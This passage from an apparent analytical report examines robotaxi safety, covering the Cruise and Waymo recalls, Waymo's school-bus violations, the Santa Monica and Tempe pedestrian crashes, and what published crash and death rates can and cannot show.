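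Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the updated version would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks. Cruise's chief executive had called the event an "extremely rare" edge case, but a large fleet could still have several such events a year.

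The recall addressed only how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an inquiry into whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed it in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The regulator therefore never ruled on whether the car should have accelerated towards a person on a crossing.

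According to Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Koopman recommends assuming that the investigations Cruise paid for present the most favourable picture possible. One of them is also heavily redacted, so the list of failures may be incomplete.

### Waymo and the school buses

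Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. The rule takes very little judgement to apply, but FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the city's school district filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in October after a similar incident in Atlanta.

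Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. A software release in August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove past it while its signals were still on, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

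The cars were instructed to keep out of a bus's way and to stay stopped while children got on or off. These instructions could conflict, and the designers had not made sure that the second always took priority. The conflict had existed for some time, but Waymo reported that it caused this behaviour only after the prediction software changed. Testing each instruction separately would probably have missed the conflict.

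Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December and reported that the fault had caused no collisions.

This explanation probably does not account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin district alone had filmed 19 violations by mid-November, and Claims Journal reports that public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, adds that many of the filmed cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that were "stopped or stopping". He is a severe critic of the company, but anyone can check this objection against the videos.

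The violations continued after the update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin district reported five more to NHTSA in November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in which Waymo tested its cars with seven buses the district provided. Two or three more violations followed.

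The immediate cause of a later incident was different: a remote worker's wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so some human drivers made the same mistake or ignored the law.

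The worker misperceived the scene, but the design allowed a car that had correctly stopped to proceed on the basis of one mistaken answer. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait until it detected that the stop arms had folded away. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, which is strong evidence that the problem continued but does not establish that the update had no effect. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the eight school months after it, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to less than 4.

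The real rates are not public. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying the company had received no citations since March.

Nobody has published an explanation of the later incidents as a group. The update may not have resolved the original conflict in every situation. Cars may also have failed to detect the bus's signals, remote workers may have given more wrong answers, or a later release may have introduced a new fault. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to a system that learns the whole driving task at once, which he expects to be harder to correct in unusual situations. Each cause would need a different remedy, and NHTSA's query is meant to identify which ones were responsible.

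### Limits on behaviour or overall risk

Waymo defended itself partly by pointing to its overall record, which it said included 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. This is an argument for judging a car by its total risk,

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …,

where p is the probability of each kind of harm and s is its severity. On this view, a car is acceptable if its R is lower than that of the human drivers it replaces.

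Koopman and Widen argue that safety should mean satisfying a set of constraints, because a low total is not enough. These constraints could limit particular kinds of harm, patterns of harm or types of behaviour. They also widen the definition of a loss to include damage to society, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine causes a loss even if it touches nobody. Their definition of risk includes the probability and severity of each event and how much the consequences matter to the people affected. An engineer would have to keep checking the constraints throughout the system's life, because new hazards will appear after release.

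They imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, including 150 pedestrians, the new system would kill 500, including 300 pedestrians. People who walk and never use the cars would be in twice as much danger. A constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule the system out.

A defender of overall risk could reply that ruling it out would mean 500 more deaths every year. If everyone divided their travel between walking and riding in the same proportions, each person's total risk would halve, even though walking had become more dangerous. A total also includes harms that nobody thought to write a constraint about, provided that investigators record them, which is an advantage on open roads because the specification is bound to be incomplete.

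The reply is less convincing when people's exposure to risk differs, and it treats the system as fixed. Engineers may be able to reduce the danger to pedestrians without losing the other benefits, and a constraint gives them a reason to try. Measuring the total is also slow, and the software may change before there is enough evidence. Koopman makes this point about Waymo, whose cars drove most of their 100 million miles on earlier versions of the software.

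For a stopped school bus, a constraint is clearly the better approach. Waiting takes a few seconds, so a good record elsewhere gives no reason to pass. The overall-risk argument is stronger against the Austin district's request that Waymo suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. If passengers switched to human-driven cars that crash more often, the suspension could cause more injuries than it prevented. Whether it would depends on how those passengers would travel and how often Waymo's cars failed to stop. Waymo declined the request, but its overall pedestrian figure measures neither.

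Koopman's comparison with human drivers is also too crude to settle the question. He counts 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi works for much of the day, and if it drove ten times as far as a private car, the two rates per mile would be about the same. His stronger point is that about 98% of the drivers who received a violation notice in the first school semester did not receive a second one, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence. The cars all ran the same driving system, so in this respect they resembled one driver who did not learn from earlier violations.

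The disagreement is limited, because Koopman and Widen would accept lower overall risk as one of the constraints. They object to using it to excuse a clear failure in a particular situation. Under their approach, somebody must still choose the constraints and decide between them when they conflict, as Waymo's two instructions about buses did.

### Making "careful" testable

Where specific rules are incomplete, laws often use words that call for judgement. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UN Regulation No. 157 prohibits automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". California requires drivers to exercise "all due care" when approaching a pedestrian on a crossing, and NHTSA is investigating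 whether a Waymo car showed "appropriate caution" near a school in Santa Monica.

These words cover situations that no rule-writer anticipated, including a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. A court can apply them after a crash by asking what a reasonable driver would have done. An engineer has to answer the same question in advance and express the answer in numbers that a machine can use.

"Careful and competent" can also mean different things. The British wording compares levels of safety, which a regulator could interpret as average safety. Koopman wants a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in every situation. Waymo's cars could meet an average standard because of their record elsewhere and still fail Koopman's test beside a school bus.

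To test either version, an engineer can build a reference driver, a model of how an attentive human would respond. The engineer has to decide what this driver can see, how fast the driver approaches, how quickly they react and how hard they brake. The most difficult choice may be when the driver should recognise the danger.

In the Cruise case, suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver starts reacting when the pedestrian enters their lane, the car covers about 8 metres before the brakes engage. The pedestrian is only 6.5 metres away, so the driver hits her at full speed, and the Cruise car looks no worse than a careful human. If the driver starts reacting when the Nissan hits her, they have about 23 metres to stop and need only 12, so the Cruise car fails the test badly. The second version seems closer to what most people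 mean by a careful driver, and Cruise's engineering investigators accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

An engineer can also turn "due care" into a rule for the moments before a conflict, such as one that forbids a car to accelerate while anybody is on the crossing ahead. This rule would have kept the Cruise car at about 9 kilometres an hour, from which it could have stopped in about 1 metre. But it might make a car crawl towards a wide crossing even when the only person on it had almost reached the far pavement. A regulator or engineer would have to decide how much delay was reasonable.

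A test also needs a pass mark. If a car makes no mistakes in n independent encounters, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it passes stopped school buses in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Even at one encounter a minute, the four-hour session in Austin would have provided only 240, and a perfect result would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 80.

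Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, so it could collect enough cases within a few weeks. But a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not record the encounter, so the count would need an independent source, such as the cameras on the buses.

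## What crashes and crash rates show

Crashes on public roads are evidence of how finished driving systems cope with people who behave unexpectedly. An investigation can establish how one car responded to one person, and a crash rate measures how often such encounters end in a crash.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

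The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision from video. A Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of a school, turned left and driven north at 17 mph (27 kilometres an hour). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left.

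The speed limit at the point of collision was 25 mph, according to the NTSB, though local accounts disagree. The 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside it. A car could leave that zone at 15 mph and easily reach 17 mph within 12 metres, so the known facts do not show that the Waymo car broke either limit. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that it was probably speeding, because school zones have a limit of 15 mph. Newton also credits the NTSB with finding that the car did not behave recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

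The NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a double-parked SUV, where the NTSB describes a queue. NHTSA adds that the collision happened during the school's normal drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

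Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026 but has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA's inquiry, which opened on 28 January, covers how the car is designed to behave around schools, whether it obeyed posted speed limits and what it did after the impact.

### Comparing the car with an attentive human

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures come from Waymo, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed.

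The gap between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph corresponds to a small difference in timing. If the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A human braking equally hard from the same speed would have slowed to 14 mph in 1.2 metres, and so would have started braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later. If the human responded a tenth of a second faster, the impact speed would fall to about 12 mph, and if they responded a tenth slower, it would rise to 16 mph. Attentive drivers' response times differ by more than that, so a range of impact speeds would be more informative than a single figure.

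Waymo calls its reference driver model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conditions*, explain how such a model can calculate a response time from a driver's surprise. A driver starts with an expectation, for example that nobody will come out from between two queuing cars. The response time is measured from the moment something first contradicts that expectation, and it depends on how quickly the contradiction becomes clear.

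Suppose a driver responds after half a second plus half the time the evidence of danger takes to build up. If a running child comes fully into view in 0.3 seconds, the driver responds after 0.65 seconds. If a car drifts out of its lane over two seconds, the driver responds after 1.5 seconds. With a fixed reaction time, the delay would be the same in both cases, and it would be unclear when the drift began to count as a danger.

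Engström and colleagues fitted their model to drivers' responses in crashes and near crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers in their own cars. These data are better than those from a laboratory test in which people press a pedal when a light comes on. But an analyst still has to decide when the evidence began to contradict the driver's expectation, and a small change in that judgement could move the result by a tenth of a second. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* tests a related model on two conflicts, a lead vehicle braking and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. The model reproduced human responses well in both, but neither involves a child coming out from behind a vehicle.

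Waymo compares the car with a human "in this same situation", which presumably means one also driving at 17 mph, so even an accurate response time would not show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. The table shows what would have happened at lower speeds if the girl had appeared at the same distance and both drivers had braked at 8 metres per second squared.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with the car's timing | Impact speed with the modelled human's timing |
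|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human who passed the queue at 10 mph would have avoided the girl, despite responding later than the car. Passing 100 metres of queuing vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer, which seems a reasonable delay outside a school at drop-off time. A driver who expected children to step out might also respond sooner when one did.

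The estimate therefore supports Waymo's claim that the car braked well, but it does not resolve NHTSA's question about caution. For that, an engineer would need a reference driver that also chooses its approach speed, based on data about how careful drivers pass schools. Such a driver would be harder to validate, because people disagree about how much to slow down and many drivers go faster than they should.

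### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name this death and the Cruise dragging as the two crashes that damaged public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was moving at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away, so it had far more room than it needed to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It also treated objects in the "other" category as stationary, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

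The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms, and it relied on the safety operator to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone and took hold of the steering wheel just before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a person monitors a machine that usually works. Uber's design left the operator about one second to notice the danger and act, after a long period with nothing to do.

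The woman's behaviour was unusual only in a legal sense. She was walking steadily across an open road, and a rule that assumed she would keep the same speed would have predicted the collision in time. The software handled her movement badly because its designers had not planned for a pedestrian there. The girl in Santa Monica gave far less warning, but the Waymo car at least began to brake when she appeared.

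Robotaxi companies have since removed the safety operator from many of their cars. Remote workers can give advice, but they cannot be expected to brake in the fraction of a second available before the Santa Monica collision. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, so anyone who knows a fleet's mileage can calculate its crash rate.

### The newest crash rates

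Waymo is the only large operator for which both miles driven and crash data are public. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China does not release crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance. The human figures come from police records and exclude motorways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

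| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

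The first three pairs of counts were calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This excluded the minor scrapes that only a robotaxi company has to report.

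Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the human total included a lot of driving in Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference.

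The IIHS study is much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists, who may be the hardest people for a car to predict. It includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate (interval 0.03 to 1.69) and its cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate (interval 0.38 to 3.69), so either could be well below or well above the human rate. Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles and is therefore the strongest evidence on both groups.

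### How the crashes began

Other road users were the main cause of most of Waymo's crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, may have been the main contributor to another five, and was not the main contributor to the remaining 54. It was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, in which somebody reported an injury or an airbag deployed.

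| How the crash happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility, including Santa Monica | 4 |

Both reviews rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote, so they may favour the company where the facts are unclear. Knowing which vehicle struck the other also does not always show what started the crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not equipped for motorway driving onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo car made no contact with either vehicle, but it had created the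 hazard by stopping.

Many shields use stopping as their fallback, but other people have to react to a stopped car, as they did in this crash. In November 2025 a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked hard but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it. The Cruise car had made the opposite mistake by moving while a person was underneath it.

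Waymo's smallest measured improvement in injury crashes is in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. There were 88, against an expected 169, a reduction of 48% compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. A car that responds quickly can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind responds in time. Some of the drivers who hit Waymo cars from behind may not have expected them to brake, although the figures do not show how many.

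### Objections to the comparisons

Zipper (2026) collects criticisms from several researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, objects that Waymo controls what data it releases and that its cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo and IIHS both partly address the second point by excluding motorways from the human figures. Teoh and colleagues could not match the remaining roads by speed limit because nobody publishes mileage broken down that way.

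The benchmark depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, whereas the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. The two sources also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. Their overall reductions in injury crashes are similar, at 82% for Waymo and 81% for the IIHS, but for San Francisco alone they are 90% and 76%. The conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower seems secure, but the exact percentage depends on choices about which reasonable researchers differ.

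Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed, and Phil Koopman expects robotaxis to cause less harm to their occupants for this reason. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because an airbag can deploy in an empty car and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. They also don't explain why fewer pedestrians were injured.

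Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety figures also need to include how much help the cars receive from remote workers. If remote advice prevents crashes, the published crash rate measures the software and the workers together. That combined rate is the right one for judging the risk to pedestrians, but it may be a poor predictor of crashes when a fleet grows faster than its remote staff.

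The most serious objection is that a safety record may not apply to the new software after a major update. Koopman therefore suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after such an update. Waymo replies, correctly, that dividing its miles into smaller periods weakens the statistics, but the problem remains. If one faulty release covered 1% of Waymo's miles and had ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add about 16 crashes to the total of 183, an increase within chance variation. An operator would need to monitor each release separately to notice the fault.

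The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it a fair standard for judging whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes that "on a limited scale" they do (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Beating this benchmark does not show that robotaxis drive as well as an attentive person. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

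### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the human one. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in m miles is

exp(−λm).

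For 95% confidence, the probability of seeing no deaths must be no more than 5% when λ equals the human death rate. The fleet therefore needs to drive ln(20)/λ miles, or about 3/λ, without a death. RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to this figure, but the fleet had already been in two fatal crashes by the time it had driven about 127 million miles. Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. According to Understanding AI, one of them began when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him.

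Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides those miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. Two fatal crashes are too few to support that comparison, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 524 million.

The comparison also mixes two ways of counting. A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national total but appears in both cars' records. A robotaxi fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the comparable human figure is the number of drivers in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By this measure, Waymo's rate of one per 64 million miles is slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to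 chance.

The choice of yardstick and the number of fatal crashes both change the distance a fleet needs.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed against RAND's national rate | Miles needed against the IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

If Waymo had no further fatal crashes in these areas by June 2026, it was about 14 million miles short of the target in the last column, less than a month's driving at its pace in the first half of the year. It had driven less than half the miles needed for the target based on RAND's national rate. One more fatal crash would add many more miles to either target. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing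 him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the areas in Waymo's comparison, but a similar crash inside them might count against the company even if its car could have done nothing to prevent it.

A safe fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. A fleet with half the human death rate would have about 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of none. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, and points to its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a low death rate more plausible, but they depend on how well the company reconstructed the crashes.

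### What the rates say about unpredictable people

Waymo says its fleet is large enough that its cars regularly encounter unexpected behaviour, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles and drivers running red lights. The fleet's low rate of injury crashes is strong evidence that a car can get through most such encounters safely without predicting them accurately.

If the cars averaged 20 mph, 271.3 million miles would take about 13.6 million hours, or 4.9 billion periods of 10 seconds. The 183 injury crashes then amount to about 4 in every 100 million periods. This is close to the threshold of 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues thought prediction sets would need, and far below the error rates that researchers have measured for prediction sets in tests. Most surprises evidently do not lead to injuries, because somebody brakes or swerves, or was never on a collision course.

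An observed crash rate describes particular cities, roads, software and human behaviour over a particular period, so it does not guarantee safety. It may not hold if pedestrians learn to step out in front of driverless cars, or if the operator makes its cars more assertive. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happened not to injure anybody. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses while its crash rates were well below the human benchmark, and in November 2026 NHTSA was still investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

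Robotaxi crash rates provide almost no evidence about exploration, because robotaxis on public roads appear to follow finished policies. A car that was still learning would deliberately take some actions that a finished policy avoids.

Suppose each Waymo car had tried one exploratory action an hour, and one such action in 10,000 had injured somebody. Over 13.6 million hours, exploration alone would have caused about 1,360 injury crashes, more than the 1,024 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The real risk of an exploratory action near people could be much higher or lower, and Waymo's record cannot narrow the range.
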